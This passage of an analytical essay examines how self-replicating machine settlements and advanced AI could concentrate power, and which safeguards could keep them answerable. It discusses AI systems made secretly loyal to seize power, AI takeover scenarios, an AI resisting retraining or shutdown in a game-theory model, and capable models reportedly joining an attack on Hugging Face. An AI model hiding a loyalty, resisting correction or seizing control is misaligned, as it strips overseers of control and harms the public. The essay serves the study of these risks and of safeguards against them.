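Owners can lose their power too. In the same interview, Duvenaud pointed out that the English aristocracy owned land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed the new wealth. English kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. A settlement's owner might likewise keep the legal title while competition or his own software's advice left him with few real choices.

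### How a few people could seize power

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardline Soviet leaders tried to take over the government, but officers would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle to coups, even in established democracies.

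Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 90 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 will obey is about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI system held those posts, they would probably all obey or all refuse. If each copy also had a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 would obey could be almost 90 per cent.

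The people who build an AI system could also make it secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally in tests and act on their behalf only after a government had put it in charge of something important. If AI systems helped design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A settlement that copied its software into every new zone would also spread it. Checksums would not reveal the loyalty, because they show only that a copy matches the original, and the loyalty would be in the original.

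A few people might also have sole access to the strongest AI systems, which could help them plan, persuade, design weapons and break into other people's computers. Restricting access can keep a dangerous system from criminals, but it also gives whoever still has it an advantage over everyone else. According to Binder, AI models had become so good at hacking that the American government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

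A machine-run settlement would add factories and robots to these advantages. Its owner could make and repair weapons without relying on human workers or outside suppliers of parts.

The plan is most vulnerable before machines can do all the work, because the leader still depends on the people he intends to replace, and they may realise what he is doing. Secret loyalties also require someone to alter a system's training without colleagues noticing. The argument is therefore strongest if automation happens quickly, or if each step has an innocent explanation, such as saving money.

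### States that no longer need their citizens

Even without a coup, a government could become less answerable to its people if machines replaced the taxpayers and soldiers it depends on. Binder compares such citizens to horses, which worked in the fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them.

Automation could also change which states are powerful. A country with few people but a large automated industry could produce more weapons than a much more populous rival, and would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. Binder adds that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. If output doubled every five years, the same lead would let it produce about 32 per cent more.

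The factor of four also applies only once rapid growth is under way. If electricity output took 4.3 years to double at first, as in Binder's model of the build-up, a country that started two years before its rival would have only about 40 per cent more electricity when the rival began.

Even four times the output might not be enough to dominate another country. The American economy is more than ten times as large as Russia's at market exchange rates, but Russia's nuclear weapons deter the United States from attacking it. A much larger industrial lead might eventually make it possible to defend against such weapons, though we can't tell when from Binder's production figures.

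His argument assumes that machines can do nearly all physical work, that the state can get the raw materials it needs, and that it can tax or own what the machines produce. He thinks the bad outcome is avoidable. He writes that the same industry could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. Whether it did would depend on the people in charge, who would no longer need everyone else's work.

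### Owners who no longer need workers

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns on their investments. In his view, only strong redistribution or shocks such as wars and wasteful heirs interrupt this growth. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

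In the past, people who owned tools needed workers to use them. If ten workers already have ten hammers, an eleventh adds little. As hammers become more plentiful, each one is worth less and labor is worth more, so workers get some of the benefit when the rich invest. If hammers could swing themselves, the eleventh would be as useful as the first, and its owner would not have to share the proceeds with a worker.

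Differences in saving would then matter much more. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn 20 per cent a year on them. If one family reinvests 90 per cent of its income and the other reinvests 50 per cent, the first will be about eight times as rich as the second after 30 years. A family with no savings that lived on wages would have nothing to reinvest once the wages stopped. In Patel's summary, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up controlling all the galaxies, and he and Trammell see no obvious solution.

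This requires machines to replace labour almost completely, owners to keep reinvesting for generations, and governments to let them keep most of their wealth. Wasteful heirs could still break up a fortune, but an owner could guard against that by putting his settlement's software in charge of his estate, with instructions to reinvest nearly everything.

Most people would also need a chance to buy shares in the machines while they still had wages. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how wealth is already becoming more concentrated as more of the returns go to private investments. SpaceX, for example, did not sell shares to the public until 2026, and those shares give their holders little say in what the company does.

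A chain of companies can separate wealth from control even further. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives an example in which someone buys 51 per cent of a company, which buys 51 per cent of each of ten others, and each of those does the same with ten more. The buyer controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only 30 per cent of their profits. Spreading shares widely could therefore make most people richer without giving them any power over a settlement.

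### Carvalho's route to oligarchy

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, combines the political and economic routes. His essay has no formal model of the whole process and no probabilities. He calls the outcome a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme one, and thinks it could result from many short-sighted steps, without a conspiracy.

Power begins to concentrate when governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. These governments also help finance the companies and protect their secrets. With this support, the companies can borrow cheaply and buy electricity suppliers, chip manufacturers and other businesses.

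Once a firm has dismissed its staff and reorganised its work around AI, it cannot easily go back, so its AI supplier can raise the price and take most of the firm's profit. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Switching suppliers would protect the firm, unless there are only a few and they act together. A machine-run settlement that sold electricity could do the same to a steelmaker that had closed its own power station.

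Workers would also lose their bargaining power. Carvalho writes that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent unrest, which would have disrupted production. Owners whose factories had no workers would not have to fear strikes. AI could also make protest harder. Carvalho cites research finding that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that this quelled it.

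The very rich might eventually stop trading with everyone else. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, spends the profit on food, clothes and services, and pays taxes. Carvalho imagines the family converting the factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and do its housework. There would be no sales or wages to tax. A settlement with high closure would be a large version of this household. The more it made for itself, the less a government could collect by taxing sales and wages.

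The last step is the least certain, because it assumes that neither law nor conscience would make the owners support people whose work they no longer needed. Carvalho expects national identity and sympathy to weaken as the rich live further apart from everyone else. But many societies support people who do no paid work, including pensioners and the severely disabled. Those people have relatives who work and vote, so such support might not last if almost nobody's work were needed, but it does show that owners' self-interest is not the only thing that supports a welfare state.

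### Temporary leads and lasting power

A company can be far ahead of its competitors without having power that nobody can undo. Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of America's oil around 1880. Its share had fallen to about two thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court had it broken up into 34 companies. New oil fields had helped competitors grow, and the company still had to obey the courts.

AI companies could also lose their lead. Carvalho thinks this became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less to develop than people had thought possible. If anyone could run advanced AI cheaply, no company could threaten a country by cutting off its access. But he expects some concentration to remain, perhaps among companies that sell services based on AI. Governments might also restrict who can use AI, and cheap AI would not make workers necessary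 again.

Cheap software would help a rival settlement less, because the rival would also need land, machines and energy. Suppose the leading settlement doubles every year and is four times as large as its rival. If the rival also doubles every year, it stays a quarter of the leader's size. If it learns from the leader and doubles every nine months, it catches up in six years. The leader can prevent this only by using its advantage to block the rival, for instance by buying up the land or persuading the government to refuse permits.

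States can also tax the leader. Carvalho warns that rich people and companies move their income abroad. When France sharply raised its top income tax rates in 2013, many high earners left, the tax raised little money, and the government soon abandoned it. But a mine or a power station can't be moved. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, and the companies keep producing because the oil is in Norway. A settlement on Earth should be easier to tax than an AI company whose main assets are patents and software. One on the Moon would be harder to seize if its owner refused to pay, though the owner might have property on Earth that a state could seize instead.

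These remedies work only while the government can still enforce its decisions. If ministers were afraid to enforce a court order against a settlement's owner because the region needed his electricity, his market lead would have become political power.

How long someone has been in charge is a poor guide to whether their power is permanent. A company might dominate a market for 40 years and then lose it to a competitor, while a group that controlled every weapon could make its position permanent within months. A better test is what could still remove the people in power, and whether those people could prevent it. Rivals, courts, voters, disobedient staff and death have all removed powerful people. A dictator's death often gives others a chance to change course, but a settlement's software might keep carrying out its owner's instructions after the owner dies.

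### Would a machine ruler have reasons for restraint?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that machines that held power and cared nothing for people might still leave them with enough to live on and work. In his model, a superintelligent AI wants zinc, which people own and produce, and it can either trade for the zinc or steal it. Thompson considers four situations.

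| Situation | What people can do | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| The government can punish theft | Punish the AI, if this costs less than the theft | Trades |
| Rival AIs control other areas | Move their production to a rival's area | Takes only part of the zinc, if it is patient |
| One AI rules everywhere | Produce less after a theft | Taxes people if it is patient, and takes everything if not |
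| The AI has only one chance to take zinc | Produce just enough to live on until it pays in advance | Pays if it is patient enough, and otherwise ignores people |

The reasoning about a single ruler resembles economists' accounts of human dictators. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it can take each year after that, T what it gets each year from taxes, and δ the value it puts on next year's zinc compared with this year's. It will choose taxes if

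δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI could take 100 tons in the first year but only 10 a year afterwards, because people would see little point in producing more. If it could instead collect 40 tons a year in taxes, it would choose taxes as long as it valued a ton next year at least two thirds as much as a ton this year. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. In his model, the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

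The model depends on people's output being worth having. Suppose the AI could seize the zinc mines and get 60 tons a year by running them with its own robots. It would do better by taking everything, however patient it was, because it would get more each year than the 40 tons it could collect in taxes.

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI might have better uses for its computers than running zinc mines. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's work would be worth the land and energy they use. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but growing their feed took land. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

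A self-sufficient settlement is close to the case where the model helps people least. Thompson writes that a self-sufficient machine would have little reason to steal but might still do great harm, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and notes that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But a settlement that made everything it needed might want nothing they could offer.

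#### Giving AI systems property and contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose using the law to make trade between people and AI systems possible before either can dominate the other. Under present law, a company owns its AI systems and can shut them down or retrain them. If a system's goals are only a 40 per cent match with the company's, the company will want to replace it with one that is an 80 per cent match. A capable system that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

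Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 points to each side, war is worth 1 to each, and a successful surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and nothing to the victim. A side that expects peace can get 4 points instead of 3 by attacking, and a side that expects an attack can get 1 instead of nothing by attacking too.

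One proposal would give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as companies can. People and AI systems could then make many small bargains, such as trading computing time for a cure for a disease. In one example, if the prospect of future trade raised the value of peace for each side from 3 points to 5, peace would be worth more than a surprise attack. A side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, so trade would make peace possible without guaranteeing it.

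Salib and Goldstein think other legal measures are less promising. Threatening an AI system with punishment would not deter it much if it already expected its owners to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would be hard to rely on, because people could revoke it later. A contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other would not work either, since a party that had been destroyed could not sue. Small contracts avoid this problem because a court can enforce each one.

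The proposal assumes that such courts keep working and that people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people may have something to sell for longer than many expect, but they do not consider the rights a cure-all. The rights might also strengthen premise 5, because a settlement that could own land and keep its profits could expand legally in its own name and use its income to gain influence. Trade would give it a reason to keep the peace, but not necessarily to stop growing.

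### Is rule by a few people better than rule by machines?

Tom Davidson argues in a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), that human rulers might be worse than machines. People who want settlements to obey their owners usually assume the opposite. Davidson thinks future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, and today's models already seem kinder, more patient and more honest to him than people do. People often gain from behaving badly, while developers can choose what behaviour to reward in an AI system.

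But Davidson also notes that companies will increasingly train AI systems to do profitable work, and that this could make the systems less nice. A model's politeness in conversation is already weak evidence of how it behaves with more freedom, since capable models took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Neither an AI nor a human ruler would be typical of its kind. AI systems that seized power would probably be ones whose training had failed, and their goals might be alien to people. A person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless or self-centred. Carvalho warns that an AI oligarchy might not be much better than the catastrophe people fear from AI itself.

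A comment on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* gives a reason to prefer a human ruler. People's values probably vary within a fairly narrow range, but nobody knows how strange an AI system's values might be. To use invented numbers, suppose that people average 50 points on a scale of decency with a standard deviation of 5, while AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 20. A ruler two standard deviations below average would score 40 if human but only 20 if an AI. Someone could therefore trust AI systems more than people in general and still fear an AI takeover more than a human one.

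Another participant in the discussion reported that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human rule was probably better in expectation. Nobody has observed either outcome, so there is no direct evidence. A human ruler would at least need breathable air and food, and so would have a reason to keep the Earth habitable, which a machine might lack. That would protect other people from some disasters but not from poverty or oppression.

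A ruler who used AI to take power would not necessarily keep it. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the leader of such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him, with few people left to keep those systems in check. If the systems were secretly disloyal, he would have made it much easier for them to take power themselves. If they handed him power as instructed, that would be evidence that they were obedient, but his own restraint might then be the only protection everyone else had.

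## Ways to keep a growing settlement answerable

Limits set beforehand would protect the people who depend on a settlement better than relying on restraint from its owners or software. Making any one of the six premises false is enough to prevent a lasting loss of control. Stopping a few owners from gaining too much power is harder, because they may also control the safeguards.

### Limits built into the machines

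#### Supplying an essential part from outside

Keeping one essential part out of a settlement's reach makes premise 1 false. Biologists already control some microbes this way. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria that lack the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. They survive in the gut, where they can absorb thymidine, but die within 72 hours outside it.

Ellery and Eiben would use two such supplies on the Moon. One is imported salt, which Ellery's machines would need to make silicones and some of their motor magnets, and to keep refining metals. The other is tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which a central mine at the lunar south pole would extract from asteroid ore. Without them, the machines could not make tool steel or vacuum tubes.

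The best supply to withhold is one that a settlement needs to grow but hardly needs to keep running. People would be more willing to stop its growth if doing so didn't cause a blackout. Salt may nearly fit, because the machines would recycle it and need new supplies mainly to expand.

Stockpiles weaken the method, because a settlement that doubles every year and receives a year's supply at a time could double once more after the last delivery. With a month's supply, it could grow by only about 6 per cent. But frequent deliveries cost more, and a late rocket would delay growth that people wanted. Ellery and Eiben also warn that central depots would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied.

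Cutting off the supply of an essential part fails as a control if the settlement finds another source or starts making the part itself. Withholding salt would not work on Mars, which has its own. Someone must also be willing to cut off the supply. If SpaceX supplied its own chips, for example, the public could stop its lunar factories only by forcing the company to withhold them.

#### Limiting the number of copies

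*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a limit on copying modelled on human cells, which can divide only about 50 times because the caps on the ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter with each division. Each machine's memory would have a tail of blank memory cells. Before making a copy, the machine would physically remove one of these blank cells, and the copy would inherit the shortened tail. When no blank cells remained, copying would end.

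If each machine builds r copies per generation, the number of machines after i generations is

P = (1 + r)^i.

If every machine makes two copies per generation, one machine becomes about 1.6 million after 13 generations, compared with only 8,192 if each makes one copy. With the cap, premise 4 no longer holds, because the settlement stops growing no matter how strong the pressure to expand is.

A machine that makes two copies per generation needs a second counter to track when both are finished. Ellery compares a failure of this counter to cancer. If every machine built three copies instead of two, 13 generations would produce 67 million machines. As a last resort, he would store a computer virus in each machine that a third copy would trigger. The virus would rewrite the machine's neural networks so that they output their own settings instead of doing useful work. Ellery also considered cutting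 all the connections in the networks, but tiny metal whiskers can grow across gaps in a circuit and might restore some of the connections.

Ellery doubts that runaway copying is realistic. In the Universe Today article *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he said that machines could spread only as far as their resources allowed, and that he works on limits partly to show people that researchers take the problem seriously. The resource limit is real but not very reassuring, because the Moon has enough rock for a settlement to grow far beyond any size its owners had approved.

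A cap on copies also limits how long a settlement can last. Suppose each generation takes a year and each machine lasts ten years. The settlement would build its last machines in year 13 and have none working after year 23. Moonbeam's engineer has to plan for much longer than that, so the colony would need a way to reset its counters. Anyone who could imitate the reset signal could remove the cap.

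The cap also does not apply to a zone that buys its robots, or to a single factory that grows outward. Freitas and Merkle explain that NASA's growing factory was to stop at a preset size. Stopping would depend on its central computer following the plan.

#### Withholding copying or evolution

Designers could also build machines that cannot copy themselves. Ellery and Eiben describe EvoSphere, a system in which robot designs can evolve but a single "birth clinic" builds every robot. Closing the clinic would stop reproduction, although existing robots would keep working.

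A central clinic of fixed capacity makes premise 2 false, because growth is then linear. If it built 1,000 robots a year, it would have built 20,000 after 20 years. A thousand robots that doubled in number every year would have become about a billion. Slower growth is also the drawback of this safeguard, and the reason Ellery and Eiben rejected central production for their own machines. The drawback might be smaller in other industries. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, holds that factories could build products molecule by molecule without self-replication.

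Preventing evolution reduces output less. It removes selection, one source of the pressure in premise 4, but leaves the software's goals and people's demand. Ellery and Eiben would keep perhaps five copies of each machine's instructions to guard against errors. They would also ban learning and let machines receive messages but not send them to one another.

The Foresight Guidelines of 1999–2000, which Freitas and Merkle helped draft, recommend encrypting the blueprints of microscopic self-copying machines so that any copying error would turn the blueprint into nonsense instead of producing a slightly different machine. They also recommend termination dates and records of all copying. These measures would not help much if the settlement had to learn in order to survive.

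#### Sending instructions from outside

Freitas and Merkle describe a "broadcast architecture" in which the building machines store no plans and a central computer directs each step. Cells work similarly, with up to ten million ribosomes making proteins by following chemical messages from the nucleus. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because the builders cannot work alone. They add that the machines would be simpler and that people could quickly switch them to new tasks.

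If people on Earth ran the central computer, premise 1 would be false, as it is for any factory they steer by remote control. The volume of data would not prevent this, since at 100 megabits per second even the trillion bits in NASA's highest estimate would reach the Moon in under three hours.

But the settlement could record the instructions and reuse them. A settlement run by modern AI would have plenty of memory for this, since a trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The safeguard would therefore work best with machines too crude to keep a copy. Ellery's machines would use magnetic core memory, an early computer technology that stored about a million bits per cubic metre, so they would need a million cubic metres of it to store a trillion bits.

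Broadcasting also puts every machine under the command of whoever runs the central computer. That would help a government stop a settlement, but it would also help an owner seize power. If an AI system ran the computer, people would have to be able to control that system.

### Limits on the owners

#### Permission in stages

A regulator could license a settlement up to a measured size and require a new application before it grew further. If each permit allowed one doubling, and building had to stop while officials considered the next permit, the settlement could not outgrow their ability to respond. With six-month reviews, a settlement able to double every three months would take nine months for each doubling. Such a rule breaks premise 2 and, if the regulator can enforce it, premise 3.

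Owners could avoid most of the delay by applying early. A settlement that doubled every year would need to apply when it reached about 71 per cent of its limit. But building would still have to stop if the answer came late.

A limit on a settlement's size encourages owners to build upwards if it is set in hectares, or to build lighter machines if it is set in tons. Ten companies could also each stay just below the limit and together exceed it many times over. A regulator could make evasion harder by counting sites that share an owner or software as one, and by measuring what share of a region's supplies they provide.

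#### Independent inspection

Staged permits work only if the regulator knows how large the settlement is, and the settlement's own reports may be wrong. On Earth, inspectors could check those reports against electricity meters, customs records and satellite pictures. They could also visit sites without warning, though this would cause some disruption and some loss of commercial secrecy.

Inspectors can detect widespread misreporting without checking every hall. If the owners had misreported 5 per cent of a zone's 1,000 halls, inspectors who visited 60 halls at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the misreported halls. Sixty visits would work almost as well for 100,000 halls if the same share were misreported. But if only one hall in 1,000 were misreported, 60 visits would have only a 6 per cent chance of finding it.

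Random visits also miss halls that are not on the list. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed its secret weapons programme, part of which was in other buildings at a centre they visited. This failure led the International Atomic Energy Agency to seek wider access, including to undeclared sites.

#### Spare capacity

Spare capacity can make premise 5 false by reducing people's dependence on the settlement, and premise 6 false by making a shutdown tolerable. In the invented region that gets 60 per cent of its electricity from a settlement, standby plants would add about half a cent to the price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour if the settlement's customers paid for them.

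The region would also have to test the reserve plants. Shutting down the settlement for one day a year would add about $8 million to electricity costs and give engineers practice in running the reserves. Without such tests, people might discover too late that the plants had no fuel or trained staff. Reserves can also fail for the same reason as the main supply. In February 2021, cold weather in Texas disabled many power stations, including gas plants that the state was counting on.

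#### Dividing ownership and command

If several owners shared the market, the region would depend less on each of them. If no owner supplied more than 10 per cent of demand, the region's existing spare capacity could replace any one of them with no loss of production. This weakens premise 5. However, electricity from smaller sites might cost more to produce, and competition could push every owner to expand.

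Owners who seem independent may share a hidden investor or the same software. *AI-enabled coups* proposes that armed forces buy AI systems from several independent developers, but warns that if all of those developers rely on one company's AI, that AI becomes a single point of failure. It also proposes that no individual command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could require approval from several senior officials, and judges might be able to veto them.

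The same report recommends that AI companies give different teams control of different stages of training, so that nobody acting alone could insert a secret loyalty. It also recommends outside audits. In one experiment it cites, teams with access to a model's training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors of a settlement would therefore need to see how its software was trained, as well as how it behaved during a visit.

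These checks would slow decisions and duplicate work. They could also fail if the government meant to enforce them became the danger. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends that legislatures and courts use AI more and gain tools for auditing automated government. That might help them keep up with a president or prime minister who no longer needed many human officials.

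#### Permits that lapse

If a settlement's permit expires unless it is renewed, supporters have to win agreement to keep the settlement going, whereas ordinarily opponents have to win agreement to stop it. If the ten regions that all had to consent to a shutdown had to consent to renewal instead, a single refusal would end the settlement rather than protect it. Requiring unanimity is probably too strict, since one region could demand concessions from the others in return for its consent, but a two-thirds vote would prevent this.

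A permit that expires unless it is renewed addresses the part of premise 6 in which people could stop a settlement but never do. The East India Company's charter worked somewhat like this. Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India when it renewed the charter in 1813, and ended all of the Company's commercial business in 1833.

If letting a settlement's permit expire would black out half a region, politicians will renew it whatever the inspectors find. Separate permits for building and operating would make the threat of expiry more believable, because the building permit could lapse and stop growth without cutting off power. Ending the operating permit would still require spare generating capacity elsewhere.

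#### Limiting machines' economic and political role

Kulveit and colleagues want institutions to stay responsive to people even when they no longer need people's work. This would mainly weaken premise 5. As a first step, they suggest that governments track AI's share of national output separately from that of labour and capital, and measure how much AI systems spend without supervision.

Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support people's work in important sectors. A ban on owning land would stop a settlement's software from leasing fields in its own name, but its human owners could still lease them. The ban would also rule out much of the trade that Salib and Goldstein hope would keep the peace between people and AI systems.

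If the state taxed a settlement and distributed the money to citizens who paid little tax themselves, they would depend more on the state while it depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a convincing account of how highly capable AI could run much of society while people kept real influence.

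### What present rules cover

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission strong powers over companies that make general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose large fines. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Because this threshold is based on training, a model could go from running one factory to running 10,000 without crossing another threshold. The Commission might be able to stop a settlement by ordering its model withdrawn, but only if people could cope with the shutdown.

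The Act's rules on high-risk systems are more relevant to dependence, because they require human oversight of AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the accord, but controls on AI development do not limit how many factories a company may build on the Moon.

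Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Embedded evaluators could notice dangerous behaviour that a company had missed or preferred not to report, which would help with premise 3. But they would work at the AI company, and the settlement might belong to one of its customers.

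None of these measures limits a settlement's cumulative physical growth or requires anyone to keep a replacement for what it supplies. Some older laws provide some of this protection. Planning authorities can refuse land, competition authorities can challenge a dominant company, and electricity grids keep reserves in case their largest power station suddenly fails. Those reserves are meant to cover an ordinary breakdown, not a month without most of the region's supply. On the Moon, Article VI would let a government limit a factory's mass when authorising it, but does not require it to.

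### Why limits tend to loosen

Nearly all of these safeguards reduce output or raise costs, so owners have a reason to weaken them and rivals have a reason not to adopt them. Suppose two rival countries have settlements of the same size that double every 12 months, and one country introduces permit reviews that lengthen its doubling time to 18 months. After six years, the other country's settlements will be four times as large.

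Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. The researchers therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps and to need international coordination.

A rule can also weaken before anyone builds the machines it is meant to control. Freitas and Merkle think the law should ban self-copying machines that are not inherently safe. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. Loosening a rule can be reasonable, too. Freeman Dyson thought the Foresight Guidelines might be too cautious,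 but noted that people could relax them with experience, as they had relaxed the early rules on genetic engineering. But a settlement may go years without trouble only because it is still small.

Less burdensome safeguards are more likely to last. In the 1980s, American authorities banned genetically engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories, which delayed the use of bacteria to clean up oil. Scientists then developed better oil-eating bacteria without genetic engineering, so the cleanup could go ahead under the ban. Similarly, an extra half a cent per kilowatt-hour for standby power plants would be easier to defend than a ban on settlements.

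It also matters who can remove a safeguard. *AI-enabled coups* notes that company policies are easy to adopt and drop, while laws are hard to pass and repeal. The paper argues that even removable safeguards would help, because many people would try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity. It also argues that rules would be easiest to agree on now, before anyone knows who will be in a position to take power.

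Trade restrictions could discourage countries from staying outside an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Governments could likewise refuse to sell chips to settlements that did not accept inspection, or to buy energy from them. This would pressure a settlement's owners only while they still needed customers or supplies from abroad.

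## How likely the full sequence is

How much people should spend on such safeguards depends partly on how likely the danger is. A lasting loss of control requires all six premises to be true of the same settlement. The chance of that is the chance of the first premise, multiplied by the chance of each later premise if all the earlier ones hold. If each of these six chances is 80 per cent, the product is about 26 per cent. If each is 50 per cent, it is about 1.6 per cent. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates, since nobody has measured any of the six chances.

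A long argument can sound convincing at every step and still probably be wrong. For the whole sequence to be more likely than not, the six premises would have to average about 89 per cent. A single weak premise also greatly lowers the probability of the whole sequence. If five premises are 80 per cent likely and one is 10 per cent likely, the product is about 3 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that somebody builds a settlement meant to run without people. If many people do, the chance that at least one settlement gets out of control rises. If 50 settlements each had an independent 1 per cent chance, the overall chance would be about 40 per cent. If they all ran the same software, the chance of at least one failure would be lower, but many might fail together.

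### One cause behind several premises

Judging each premise separately and then multiplying can give a badly wrong answer, because one cause may make several premises true together. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI becomes extremely capable. Each premise has a 90 per cent chance of holding if it does, and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. Each premise then has a 41 per cent chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives 0.5 per cent. The correct answer is about 16 per cent, almost all of it from the case in which AI is extremely capable.

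The conditional chances already allow for this. In the example, the chance of premise 2 rises from 41 to 66 per cent if premise 1 holds, because a settlement that can sustain itself is evidence that AI is very capable. If the first five premises hold, the sixth has a 90 per cent chance.

Very capable AI could plausibly run repairs without people, speed up construction and find ways around limits. But it could also help people detect and respond to oversteps. The premises can work against one another too. If a settlement broke its limits while still small, it might alarm a government into acting early, which would make premise 6 less likely.

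Good safeguards can make premise 6 look worse than it is. Suppose people could reverse 90 out of 100 oversteps, and better monitoring then prevents 80 of those 90 and 2 of the other 10. The share that people cannot reverse rises from 10 per cent to 44 per cent, even though the number falls from 10 to 8. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about recovery from catastrophes.

### Other routes to the same end

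The product covers only one route to a lasting loss of human control. People could also lose control to a settlement that never broke a rule, or to AI spread through ordinary companies and ministries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the outcomes that follow a catastrophe from those that do not:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Here E is a permanent outcome such as extinction or disempowerment, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding every such outcome if the catastrophe happens. For example, if a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and Q is 80 per cent, the first term is 2 per cent. If gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe has a 3 per cent chance, the total is 5 per cent, and someone who considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

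A few owners would need three things to gain power: size, influence and irreversibility. Multiplying three chances of 80 per cent gives 51 per cent, and multiplying three of 50 per cent gives 12.5 per cent. Having fewer requirements does not prove that this outcome is more likely, because the size requirement combines several steps that the six-premise argument counts separately.

### What experts have estimated

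No survey is known to have asked experts about a machine-run settlement. The closest ones ask about much broader outcomes.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About a tenth replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses. The mean estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 18.3 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent.

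The 2023 survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 1,321 people who answered the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. By the next survey the median had doubled, while the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. This difference may partly reflect a preference for round numbers.

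The settlement route is only one way of reaching that outcome, so anyone who accepts one of these figures should give the route the same figure or a lower one. The question also leaves unclear whether permanent rule by a few people would count as disempowerment of the species.

The answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked another group only about cases where people's inability to control advanced AI led to the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the figure for all causes, although one cause cannot be more likely than all causes combined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites median forecasts that differed by more than 69 years when researchers answered differently worded questions about automation.

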